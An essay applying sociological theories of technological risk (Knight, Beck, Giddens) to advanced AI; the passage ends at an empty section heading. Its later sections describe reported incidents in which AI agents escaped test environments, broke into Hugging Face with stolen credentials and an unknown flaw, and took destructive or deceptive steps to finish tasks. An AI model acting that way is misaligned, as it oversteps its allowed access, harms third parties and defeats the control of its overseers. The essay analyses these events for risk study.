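# Sociological theories of technological risk and their application to advanced AI

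## What sociologists mean by risk

The sociology of technological risk is the study of how modern societies create dangers through their own technology and then argue about them. It took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s, largely around nuclear power, and sociologists have since applied its theories to genetic engineering, climate change, finance and artificial intelligence. Many of them distrust the familiar idea that an expert can put a number on a hazard and that anyone who rejects the number is being irrational.

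### Expected loss

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of the word. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause or its probability, or it can describe a decision made when the probabilities are known. The fifth meaning, which is standard in many disciplines and the only one some analysts accept, is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. If several outcomes are possible, the analyst calculates this product for each and adds them up.

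Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the seventeenth century, but according to the Encyclopedia, the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear plants, brought this sense of "risk" into risk analysis. When analysts compare nuclear energy with fossil fuels quantitatively, they usually compare expected losses, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. They also usually take the probabilities to be facts about the world, such as frequencies, and not just degrees of somebody's belief.

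Suppose two towns each have a factory. Each year, the first factory has a one-in-two chance of an accident that would kill two people, and the second has a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100,000. Both have an expected loss of one death a year (0.5 × 2 and 0.00001 × 100,000), so an analyst who goes by expected loss alone must call the risks equal. Over thirty years, the first factory will kill about thirty people, two at a time. The second will very probably kill nobody, but there is a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that it wipes out the town.

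The two towns also differ in how well they can check the estimate. After thirty years the first has seen some fifteen accidents, enough for people to have noticed if the engineers had got the probability badly wrong. In the second town, suppose the true chance is one in 10,000, ten times what the engineers believe, so the expected loss is ten deaths a year. Thirty years without an accident would be 99.97% likely on the engineers' figure and 99.7% likely on the true one, so the town can learn almost nothing from those years about which figure is right.

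When an event has never happened, analysts often have to estimate its probability from the failure rates of parts, which is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Multiplying the three chances gives one in a billion, but that answer holds only if the valves fail independently. A single fire in the factory hall, or one mistake that the maintenance crew repeats, can disable all three.

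Expected loss is still useful. An analyst can report the worst case beside the average, or list each scenario with its own probability and consequences. It is harder to decide what to do when nobody has good grounds for any value of p.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty before sociologists took up the subject. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The test is whether there is a group of similar cases to count. An insurer of 10,000 houses cannot tell which of them will burn next year but can estimate fairly well how many will. Knight observed that over a large number of ventures, such losses become a fixed cost, like rent. When a situation is close to unique, there is no such group, and people can only form an opinion about how things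 will go.

Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Even true uncertainties show some regularity once somebody groups them. And a person facing a single decision will usually turn a mere opinion into odds, then feel about those odds as a gambler feels about dice. A percentage may therefore express an opinion rather than a count of past cases.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He considered roulette not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately so. But he wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or when a new invention will become obsolete. People still have to act, and Keynes thought they cope by behaving as if they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage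 by its probability.

Philosophers have since pointed out that very little counts as risk if the distinction is applied strictly. Outside textbook cases with fair coins, hardly anyone knows a probability for certain, so treating a decision as one "under risk" is a deliberate simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps a practical version of the distinction, in which engineers can treat the failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented history as known, while an expert's estimate for a new type of component needs constant revision.

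Sociologists took up this idea and made it political. In *Living in the world risk society* (2006), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck quoted Keynes's passage at length and complained that economists had since neglected it. Beck thought governments promise security more insistently when they cannot calculate the dangers they are promising to prevent. *The Politics of Uncertainty* (Scoones and Stirling, 2020) likewise treats uncertainty as a matter of political values and choices, which better modelling alone will not settle.

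### Found or made?

Sociologists of risk disagree about whether a hazard has a certain size regardless of whether anybody knows it. Realists hold that it does, and that experts try to measure that size and sometimes fail, while the public guesses at it and is often wrong. Psychologists in the 1970s frequently worked on this assumption. They treated a layperson's "subjective risk" as an estimate of the objective risk, so they could mark it right or wrong. The assumption became harder to defend as researchers found that people's judgements also depended on things the official measure left out, such as whether they had any control over the hazard and whether it involved tampering with nature.

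Constructionists hold that risks are at least partly created by how a society defines them. The extreme form of this view denies that there is any reality outside language. The milder and more plausible form accepts that reactors melt down and people die, but holds that society decides which harms to count, to which people, over what period, and by what standard of proof.

There is a good argument for that milder view, because even R = p × h depends on choices that can't be settled by measurement. A hazard that kills ten pensioners does as much harm (h) as one that kills ten schoolchildren if the analyst counts deaths, but less if the analyst counts years of life lost. Setting a standard of proof also involves a choice. Scientists generally guard harder against announcing an effect that isn't there than against missing a real one. That rule is unsuitable for a suspected fault in an aircraft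 engine, where it is plainly better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to miss a real fault. When the first toxicity tests on a chemical are inconclusive, reasonable people disagree about how much evidence should trigger a restriction, and they can't resolve that disagreement by studying the molecule. Beck drew the political conclusion that risk does not reduce to probability times harm, and that some people have far more power than others to define it.

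A realist can accept all this and still reply that changing the measure does not change who dies. One of Beck's own examples supports this reply. Chemists had known of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators, for about forty-five years when Rowland and Molina proposed in 1974 that these gases were destroying the ozone layer. Until then, no one had defined the risk. An extreme constructionist would have to say that there was no risk before then, which is hard to believe, and Beck did not believe it. He did maintain that risk is the anticipation of catastrophe, and that people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act, however safe their world may objectively be. That seems right as a claim about politics, but it does not help someone decide which of two disasters to prepare for.

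Several writers have looked for a position between realism and constructionism. Rosa (1998), in *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, described one called "Reconstructed Realism", which starts from realist principles and tries to accommodate the best of the rival approaches. Rosa defines a risk as a situation in which something that people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Societies differ in what they value, but a physical fact, such as whether a valve sticks, is the same for all of them. *Contradictory approaches?*, a journal article on the same dispute, argues that it arises because constructionists study how people communicate about risks and neglect how industry physically produces them, while realists do the reverse. The two camps may be converging. In a review of the field, Taylor-Gooby and Zinn found psychologists moving towards constructionism and some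 sociologists moving towards realism.

### The accidents and the authors

Sociologists drew much of the material for these theories from three accidents. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 prompted the American sociologist Charles Perrow to ask whether some systems are bound to fail. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, and another American sociologist, Diane Vaughan, later reconstructed how NASA had come to approve the flight. The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, followed that April. Beck's *Risk Society* came out in German the same year and was read by people who had just been told to keep their children indoors because of the fallout. In Britain, the fallout led Brian Wynne to study how government scientists dealt with sheep farmers.

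Other theories did not arise from a single disaster. In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, responding to the American environmental movement, asked why a group fears some dangers and disregards others. Niklas Luhmann in Germany and Anthony Giddens in Britain began with general theories of modern society and went on to study risk. John Downer has studied how engineers certify aircraft as safe, and Harry Collins and Robert Evans have tried to define what makes someone an expert.

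Perrow, Vaughan and Downer are closer to the realist end, because they want to explain why machines and organisations fail. Douglas and Wildavsky are much closer to the other end, as is Luhmann, who distinguishes a risk from a danger by whose decision people hold responsible. Beck is hard to place, which critics have complained about. Lupton's survey of the field, *Risk*, groups the theories by subject instead: Douglas on culture, Beck and Giddens on the risk society, and work building on the philosopher Michel Foucault about how authorities use the language of risk to govern people's conduct.

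### The hazards of advanced AI

Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, including those expected soon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives workable definitions of the main terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its day. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools and taking actions such as creating files or browsing the web. Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It can arise because developers train a model on vast amounts of data, adjusting the connections in a network until its performance improves, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. As a result, they often cannot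 predict how the model will behave.

AI systems have quickly become more capable. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year, agents were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described agents doing valuable work in science as well as software, and pointed to escalating cyber risks. Performance remains uneven, and a system that handles expert-level mathematics can still get a simple question about a picture wrong.

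Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, which differ enough that counting four hazards is more convenient.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for instance through fraud, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. An accident happens when the system fails to do what its developer or user intended, as when it invents a fact or writes faulty code. If the system is an agent, it may do damage before a human can step in. Diffuse social harm builds up from the ordinary use of AI by very large numbers of people, even when no system fails. Possible examples are fewer openings for young workers in some occupations and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI.

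Loss of control is the most disputed of the four, partly because people define it differently. Broadly, it means that AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and cannot readily be stopped. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the systems must be operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for that. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued the company over that breach and others, 80 "loss-of-control incidents" in all by the count in Linford (2026), *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*. An incident that engineers eventually stop can count as loss of control under the broad definition but not under the stricter one, so whether loss of control has already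 happened depends on the definition used.

The evidence is uneven, as one would expect from Knight's distinction. Bengio and colleagues could cite robust findings on AI-generated media and weaknesses in software, but even there they had little systematic data on how often harm occurs. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

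## How Beck and Giddens explain manufactured risk

Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens argued that by the late twentieth century the most troubling dangers came from human knowledge and industry rather than from nature. Giddens called these dangers manufactured risk, and Beck called a society increasingly occupied with managing them a risk society. Neither theory requires life to have become more dangerous on average.

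### From side effect to suspicion

Beck (1986) argued in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his best-known book, that the industries that freed Western Europe from want also produced hazards that nobody had asked for. West German farmers, for example, raised their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983. Grain yields doubled and potato yields rose by a fifth, but meadow birds and wild plants grew scarce, the soil lost fertility, and government advisers feared that nitrate would eventually seep into the groundwater that people drank.

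Nobody intended these risks, and Beck thought the phrase "side effect" gave producers a kind of licence. A firm that calls damage an unforeseen side effect admits the damage but excuses itself, on the grounds that nobody could have prevented it.

People also need science to discover these hazards, so victims depend on experts to learn that they are victims. In the early nineteenth century, anyone could smell that the Thames was foul, and sailors who fell in reportedly choked on the fumes before they could drown. But a mother cannot see or taste pesticide in her own milk. Even after a laboratory finds it, somebody has to connect her flat in suburban Munich with a chemical plant and with the European rules that push farmers towards mass production, and other experts can dispute each of those connections.

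Some of those experts also helped to create the problem. In the English edition of *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) divided the history of applied science into two phases. At first, scientists studied a world they had not made. They could blame disease and bad harvests on nature or ignorance, and they dealt with their own mistakes among themselves, usually by proposing more research. In the second phase, they increasingly study the results of earlier science. For example, one chemist tests food for a compound that another designed. Critics of industry recruit their own scientists, and the public watches the experts contradict one another. Beck concluded that people increasingly need science, even as its findings become less able to settle public arguments.

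Officials and companies respond by promising safety. In the 2006 lecture, Beck mocked ministers who jump into rivers or feed their children hamburgers to prove that all is well. The hamburgers were a British response to BSE, or "mad cow disease". An accident discredits a minister who has promised absolute safety, but it need not discredit one who said that the chance of harm was small. Politicians go on making such promises because, in Beck's view, doing too little harms them more than doing too much.

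Eventually people stop trusting science, business and government to manage risks for them and begin to suspect these institutions of causing the risks. However, they still depend on them. A shopper deciding whether to buy genetically modified food can check its long-term effects only through the experts the shopper has come to doubt. Beck calls the whole process reflexive modernisation, meaning that modern societies must deal with the consequences of their own modernisation.

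### What Beck thought was new

Beck equated risk with the anticipation of catastrophe, so he held that a risk ends when the catastrophe happens. After a terrorist attack, for example, people are already anticipating another attack, a recession or the loss of civil liberties.

Beck described the new global risks as de-localised, incalculable and impossible to compensate for, and he kept the same three features in *World at Risk*.

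De-localisation takes three forms. It is spatial when a risk crosses borders, as climate change does. It is temporal when the effects are delayed, as with nuclear waste, which may harm people born long after the power station has closed. It is social when so many people are involved that nobody can say with confidence who caused which harm, as with the long chain of lenders, traders and regulators in a financial crisis.

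For Beck, a risk is incalculable when scientists do not know enough to work out its consequences and people disagree about which consequences matter. It is not compensable when no payment could make up for the harm. Industrial societies had tolerated accidents partly because they could compensate the victims, and Beck took the lack of private insurance for nuclear plants as a sign that this arrangement no longer worked. Following the French thinker François Ewald, he argued that precaution then replaces compensation, and that governments try to prevent harms whose existence nobody has proved.

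Beck saw that acting without knowing the risk could go very badly. He believed that the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 at least partly to prevent terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, though they could not know whether this would happen. Yet a decision to do nothing would also have rested on ignorance. Beck offered no rule for choosing between acting and doing nothing, and conceded that in such cases the line between reason and hysteria blurs.

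### The case of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are an example of manufactured risk. When chemists developed them as coolants around 1930, they seemed safer than some earlier refrigerants because they didn't burn or poison people. But CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

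The hazard CFCs posed to the ozone layer fits Beck's description closely. It was a side effect of a product that worked well. Chemists had made the gases, and it took other chemists to discover the danger in 1974, because no one on the ground could have felt the ozone thinning.

All three forms of de-localisation are also present. A leaking refrigerator in Ohio affects the ozone layer over Chile. The gases last for decades, so people born after a factory closes still live with what it released. No doctor can trace a patient's skin cancer to a particular manufacturer. An analyst calculating risks in 1950 would have left out ozone loss, rather than underestimated its probability, because it would not have occurred to them to estimate it.

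Beck muddles the science when he describes damage to the ozone layer as the first link in a chain that leads to climate change. CFCs do warm the climate, but mainly because they are greenhouse gases, which is separate from their effect on ozone.

The outcome of the ozone case is a bigger difficulty for Beck. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the gases. They later tightened the limits into a phase-out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Beck could reply that he had said in 1986 that shared hazards would push hostile states into agreements. That is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that existing institutions can only pretend to control such risks. The case supports his account of how manufactured risks arise much better than his account of what governments can do about them.

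### Who is responsible, and who decides

Beck uses the term "organised irresponsibility" for arrangements under which many parties help to cause a harm and none can be held to account for it. For example, it is hard to say who was to blame for damage to the ozone layer in 1960. The chemists who developed CFCs had solved a real problem, manufacturers sold a lawful product, families bought refrigerators, and regulators had no evidence to act on.

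Beck used pesticides to show how each party to a risk can blame another. "Everyone is cause *and* effect, and thus *non*-cause," he wrote. Farmers can say that European farm policy forces them to produce intensively. Officials license the chemicals on scientific advice. The scientists test one substance at a time, although people eat, drink and breathe many together, and several insignificant doses may add up to a significant one.

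Beck's *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* explains that society divides responsibility among science, business, law and politics. Each institution is competent in its own field, but none has to answer for what they produce together. The division of labour that makes a modern economy efficient therefore makes its damage hard to attribute, even when nobody has been careless.

Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, traces the phrase "organised irresponsibility" back before Beck to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used it in 1951. Mills thought that people in earlier societies could see who had power over them and whom to rebel against, whereas people facing remote organisations feel a vaguer anxiety. Galantino applies the idea to a fatal accident in 2007 at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin. The trial found serious individual fault, which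 seems to be evidence against Beck, but Galantino argues that when a court singles out dangerous individuals, it fails to examine the organisation around them and the belief that it can control every hazard. That may well be right, but the trial still shows that a complex organisation does not always protect the people who run it. The claim that "none can be held to account" therefore seems too strong, and it is often more accurate to say that the wrong people, or too few, are held to account.

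Somebody must decide that a risk exists before anyone can assign blame for it. Beck calls the rules and powers that settle this "relations of definition", by analogy with Marx's relations of production, which settle who owns the factories. They cover who may say what counts as a risk, what proof is needed, and who must supply it. Who must supply the proof often decides the outcome. When tests on a chemical are inconclusive, it stays on sale if officials treat it as safe until somebody proves it harmful, but stays off the market if they treat it as harmful until somebody proves it safe.

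Reporting average exposure can also obscure the risk to particular groups. In 1985 West Germany's council of environmental experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck compared this to saying that two men ate an apple each on average when one of them ate both. The council also reported that children living near industrial sources sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead, but a reader who stopped at the average would have concluded that there was no lead problem and overlooked those children.

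### Giddens on external and manufactured risk

In *Risk and Responsibility*, Giddens (1999) distinguished external risk from manufactured risk. An external risk strikes a person unexpectedly but happens often enough across a whole population for insurers and governments to plan for it. His examples are sickness, disability and unemployment. Unemployment is not an act of nature, but it counts as external because it occurs regularly. This regularity makes external risk similar to what Knight called measurable uncertainty. Manufactured risk comes from the progress of human knowledge, especially science and technology, and past experience is a poor guide to it. People often do not know what the risks are, let alone how likely they are.

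Giddens attributed the shift to the "end of nature" and the end of tradition. Nature has ended in the sense that humans have now altered almost every part of the physical world. He suggested that at some point in the previous fifty years, people had begun to worry more about what they had done to nature than about what it could do to them. With the end of tradition, custom no longer determines whom a woman marries, whether she works or what her family eats, so she has to choose amid conflicting advice.

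Trust has a larger place in Giddens's theory than in Beck's. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he described how modern people depend on what he called abstract systems, which are either bodies of expertise, such as medicine or aviation, or impersonal tokens, such as money. Airline passengers, for example, never meet the engineers who designed the wings, so they trust the system more than any person in it. They need this trust because they cannot check the wings themselves. Contact with staff still matters, since relaxed, cheerful cabin crew help maintain passengers' confidence in engineering the crew had no part in.

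In the lecture, Giddens argued that this trust once came more easily. For about two centuries, people treated science as a kind of tradition and took their opinions from experts. Now they encounter scientific findings every day and see them reversed. Doctors used to encourage smoking as a way to relax. Researchers thought red wine was harmful, then decided that a little did more good than harm, and many have since come to doubt that. Giddens uses "reflexivity" to mean the habit of constantly revising what one does in light of such information. People can't opt out of it, because ignoring the latest study is also a choice.

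Giddens also explained how honest officials lose trust. People accuse them of scaremongering if they publicise a danger that turns out to be small, and of a cover-up if they play down one that turns out to be large, though nobody knows at the time which it will be. Even success may count against them. If a frightening campaign about AIDS persuades people to change their sexual behaviour, and fewer of them are infected than the experts predicted, the campaign will look exaggerated because it worked.

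### Where they differ

Scott Lash and Brian Wynne wrote in their introduction to the English edition of Beck's book that Beck and Giddens had developed these similar ideas largely independently. Giddens came to them from abstract theory about how individual action and social structure produce each other. Beck had studied institutions, and his early research was on work and the professions.

Beck and Giddens disagreed about whether knowledge drives reflexive modernisation, a question Beck raised in the title of a chapter of *World Risk Society*, "Knowledge or Unawareness?". Giddens argued that people change their society because they keep learning about it, whereas Beck argued that modern societies undermine themselves through effects that nobody knows about, and that reflection comes later, if at all. In the case of CFCs, Beck's process began when the first refrigerator leaked, but Giddens's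 kind of reflexivity could begin only in 1974, when scientists warned that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

Beck's account seems better at explaining where surprises come from, and Giddens's at explaining how people behave once they have learned to expect them. The two accounts are compatible as long as "reflexive" isn't used to mean both the source of surprises and people's response to them.

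Beck and Giddens also differed in temperament and politics. Giddens thought risk had a positive side, as a source of enterprise and choice. He complained that writers on environmental risk and writers on financial risk ignored one another, and included Beck's *Risk Society* among his examples. Giddens also doubted that precaution was always wise, since the balance of benefit and harm from a new technology is often impossible to judge and boldness may be better. He wanted parliaments to take up these questions because protest movements cannot weigh one group's interests against another's. Beck put more hope in citizens' movements and in alliances across borders.

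Their sharpest practical disagreement is about individual responsibility. Giddens thought that people whose habits affect their health, such as smokers, must accept some responsibility for it. Beck considered talk of the "responsible consumer" a cynical way for institutions to cover up their own failure. How much responsibility individuals can take depends largely on the hazard. Smokers know about the hazard and can try to stop, but no individual can control the thickness of the ozone layer.

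### Objections

Critics have long complained that Beck could not decide whether risks are real. He listed poisoned rivers and dying forests as facts. He also insisted that the risks people deny grow especially fast, which only makes sense if risks exist regardless of what anyone believes. Yet he called risks "both real and unreal", and later wrote that "There is no ontology of risk", meaning that risks do not exist independently the way things do.

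Separating the damage from the risk makes much of this consistent. The dead fish are real damage, while a risk concerns fish that have not died yet, which people can know about only through models, warnings and pictures that others may dispute. Mythen and Walklate (2016), in *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis*, add that the ambiguity was deliberate, because Beck preferred "both/and" to "either/or". But that explains the ambiguity without resolving it. Beck observed that a company's sales may collapse over an alleged poison whether or not the science holds up. If so, his theory needs a way to tell well-founded alarms from false ones, which he never provided.

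Beck acknowledged the objection that people have always endangered themselves. Europeans had been destroying forests for centuries, and medieval streets were full of excrement. But he argued that these older hazards were local, that people could see or smell them, and that they came from too little hygiene, whereas modern hazards come from too much industry. Modern hazards can also threaten far more people than the risk Columbus took with his own life, since a nuclear war could kill everyone.

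The argument about the senses is weak. Cholera killed thousands of Londoners in the nineteenth century through drinking water that could look clean, and they too needed scientists to find the cause. The argument from scale is stronger, because no earlier society could have destroyed itself in an afternoon or altered the planet's climate within a few generations. Pollution therefore differs from earlier dangers mostly in degree, while nuclear weapons and perhaps a few other technologies differ in kind, although Beck wrote as if they all marked the same sharp break with the past.

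The best-known dispute is about class. Beck summed up his view as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He also described a boomerang effect, in which hazards eventually come back to the people who profit from them. For example, a rich country exports pesticides and then imports them again in tea and cocoa beans. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, replied that hazards seldom come back to those who profit from them. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, many poor residents, most of them African-American, could not leave because they had no transport. Mythen also quotes the sociologist Alan Scott, who pointed out that smog is as hierarchical as poverty as long as some places are less smoggy than others.

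Beck had acknowledged that the poor suffer more. In the same 1986 chapter, he wrote that wealth collects at the top of society and risks at the bottom, and he described the toxic gas leak at Bhopal in India, which had killed some 3,000 people within a week. He argued, however, that wealth protects people less as hazards grow. A rich family can buy better food, but it shares its neighbours' water supply and air, and it has fewer places to escape to as hazards grow. He later called climate change both hierarchical and democratic.

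That prediction could be wrong even if the hazards do grow. The sociologist Dean Curran argues that growing risk makes class matter more, because access to the remaining safe places increasingly depends on money. The two positions don't differ on all-out nuclear war, which nobody can pay to avoid. Curran and Mythen are more convincing on floods, heat and polluted air, where wealthy people can buy higher ground, air conditioning and a car.

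The evidence for the theory as a whole is thin, as Beck acknowledged. In the preface to *Risk Society*, he describes the book as projective theory "without any methodological safeguards", meant to glimpse a future that was only beginning to appear. Mythen objects that Beck kept returning to a few spectacular examples, such as nuclear accidents and genetic technology, and treated them as typical. This blurs the distinction between hazards that analysts can estimate fairly well and those that remain hypothetical. Beck also asserted, without data, that fear of such disasters had displaced older concerns about jobs and income.

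Some research supports Beck. Mythen cites surveys in which people rated nuclear technology and chemical warfare as far more frightening than smoking or drinking, and case studies that found public unease about BSE and genetically modified food. Rasborg (2021) recounts in *Ulrich Beck* that Beck also directed a large research project from 1999 to 2009, with economists, lawyers and historians as well as sociologists, partly to give the theory a firmer empirical basis. Even so, his defenders Mythen and Walklate concede that the theory has shortcomings when compared with actual trends. They recommend using its individual concepts where they help, without adopting the grand theory.

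Beck held that governments lose authority because they cannot keep their promises of safety. David Goldblatt, another critic whom Mythen quotes, thought it more convincing to blame their failure to stop the rise in long-term unemployment. Both explanations fit the same decline in support for the main parties. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to compare places that lost jobs but had no safety scandal with places that had a safety scandal but kept their jobs. Beck's examples do not provide that comparison.

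## How well the risk society account fits advanced AI

Advanced AI is a manufactured risk by definition, because people made it, but this doesn't distinguish it from any other technology. Beck thought such risks typically had global reach, delayed effects, untraceable causes and harm beyond compensation. Whether advanced AI has these features depends a good deal on which of its hazards is being considered.

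Few sociologists at first looked into how well the risk society account fits advanced AI. In *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy*, Curran (2017) described a "benign mutual neglect" between researchers who study digital economies and those who study risk, and used Beck's theory to connect the two.

### Reach and delay

AI has global reach. A company can offer the same model in most countries at once, so any fault in the model is present in all of them. Agents can also cross borders without anyone sending them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company's agents attacked or gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

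In *AI and cybersecurity*, Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues looked for Beck's themes in articles about AI and security in the technology magazine WIRED, and found several, including global reach, changes in public trust, and an uneven spread of risks and benefits. This is weak support for Beck, since it shows only that journalists at one magazine describe AI much as he described pollution. The researchers also thought WIRED favoured technical solutions and gave little space to ordinary people or non-Western voices.

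Delay varies more. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was quick, lasting about two and a half days, and the victim noticed it, although California alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs for weeks that its agents were getting out of their test environment. Diffuse social harm is much closer to what Beck had in mind. Curran's examples include changes in how people spend time together and alone, and the threat that AI will worsen unemployment and inequality. Suppose a firm that used to hire five graduates a year now hires three and gives the remaining work to an AI system. The two people it would have hired don't know that they missed out. Like the mother with pesticide in her milk, they need an expert to tell them that they have been harmed, and other experts may attribute the lost jobs to interest rates instead.

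### Who did it, and why it happened

Scientists know how CFCs cause harm but cannot trace a patient's illness to one producer. Harm from the leading AI models is easier to trace to a producer because only a few companies make them, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack within the month. Explaining why a model behaved as it did is much harder.

White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argued that developers share this difficulty with everyone else. When developers train a neural network, its artificial neurons become sensitive to patterns in the data, but developers have to infer what those patterns are from the network's responses to new inputs. White and Lidskog gave the example of a student who trained a model to separate photographs of animals from other photographs. The model had learned to detect the blurred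 backgrounds that photographers use to make an animal stand out. It might have passed many tests before anyone gave it a picture of a dog with a sharp background. Engineers cannot be sure they have removed the cause of a failure if they are unable to find it.

White and Lidskog described three limits to what anyone can know about AI. Developers cannot learn everything about a system's behaviour before people start using it, partly for lack of time and money and partly because trained networks are hard to interpret. Research also uncovers new gaps in knowledge, and some surprises are impossible to anticipate. The last two limits apply to any science, including the chemistry of refrigerants, so the argument that AI is special depends on the first. White and Lidskog advised assuming that surprises will come and limiting the damage a system could do where people use it.

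They wrote before ChatGPT existed, but developers have since said much the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay, "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). This strains the kind of trust that Giddens described. His airline passengers rely on engineers who can explain why the wings hold, whereas people who rely on an AI model are trusting experts who lack an equivalent explanation.

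*Systemic AI risks* (2025), a talk at a European sociology conference, proposed a further difference. Older theories attribute uncertainty to an unpredictable environment or to human ignorance, but with general-purpose AI it seems to come from the breadth of the system's abilities. The contrast is probably overstated, because engineers who cannot list what their model might do are ignorant in the ordinary sense. Still, the list is unusually long, since a developer has to consider what a model might do in a hospital, a bank and a biology laboratory, whereas a chemist foreseeing the danger of CFCs had to work out only what one family of gases would do in the air.

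The concentration of advanced AI in a few firms is less helpful for tracing a harm to its source when many systems contribute to it. Our hypothetical graduates would have trouble identifying the model that kept them from getting a job, because several companies' products together reduced hiring.

### What people cannot undo

Human extinction caused by AI would best fit Beck's description of a catastrophe that cannot be compensated, because no one would survive to receive compensation, but the evidence about this risk is also the most disputed. The damage from break-ins by AI agents so far has been partly reversible. Engineers have been able to rebuild servers and change passwords, but a hospital patient whose records an agent has copied cannot make them secret again.

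Curran was concerned with a more ordinary kind of irreversibility. Digital companies introduce a product, people reorganise their work and private lives around it, and by the time a parliament debates it, the product is what Curran calls a fait accompli. Legislators may still have the legal power to ban it, but their voters now depend on it. In a 2025 article on the news site TechCentral, Curran added that these companies keep most of the benefits of a vast social experiment while passing the risks to everyone else, and that they remove the non-digital alternatives people might have returned to. Curran compared the situation with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but said that prosperity hid the warning signs then, while today's cyberattacks and outages are visible to anyone. Curran still expected governments to do little until a crisis hit the whole of society.

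The lawsuit is a partial test of that prediction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Few governments depend more on these companies, yet California sued one of them. But it sued only after an attack, which is roughly what Curran would have expected.

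The sociologist Volker Schmidt is more pessimistic, and sees little reason to expect politics or ethics to contain the risks that leading experts describe, if those risks are real. *Taming AI with morals?* (2025), a summary of his article by the publisher KeAi, gives his reasons. AI develops so fast that a law may be obsolete when it takes effect. Effective rules would need worldwide agreement and enforcement, which rivalry between states makes unlikely. AI is also getting cheaper, and anyone can download some models for free. Schmidt thinks ethics cannot substitute for regulation because moral traditions conflict and nobody can reliably enforce them.

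Schmidt's argument is strongest for models that companies have already published, since no government can recall every copy. It is weaker for the most capable new models, because training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, so governments can at least find the sites they would need to inspect. Governments also phased out CFCs despite their rivalries, but that was easier because manufacturers could use other coolants and because CFCs, unlike AI models, can't be downloaded.

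### Agents that pursue goals

Beck distinguished catastrophes that are side effects, such as climate change and financial crises, from intentional ones, such as terrorist attacks. Misuse of AI belongs in the intentional group, while job losses caused by AI are side effects. Harm caused by an AI agent in pursuit of a goal does not fit well in either group.

Nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff wanted to attack Hugging Face, so in that respect the attack was a side effect of testing. But the agents looked for a way past security barriers, whereas CFCs drifted into the stratosphere because of their chemistry. Hundreds of agents coordinated their actions, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. The state says that such models often take destructive or deceptive steps to finish their assigned tasks.

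Engineers can plan how to contain a gas by studying how it moves, because it will keep moving the same way. A capable AI agent may try another route if a barrier stops it from completing its task. The people guarding against it therefore have to think somewhat as they would about a burglar, even though no human is attacking. Beck's theory offers little help with this kind of prevention. It is more useful on the question of blame, since the absence of a human attacker makes it tempting to treat the event as nobody's fault.

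### Producers who announce the danger

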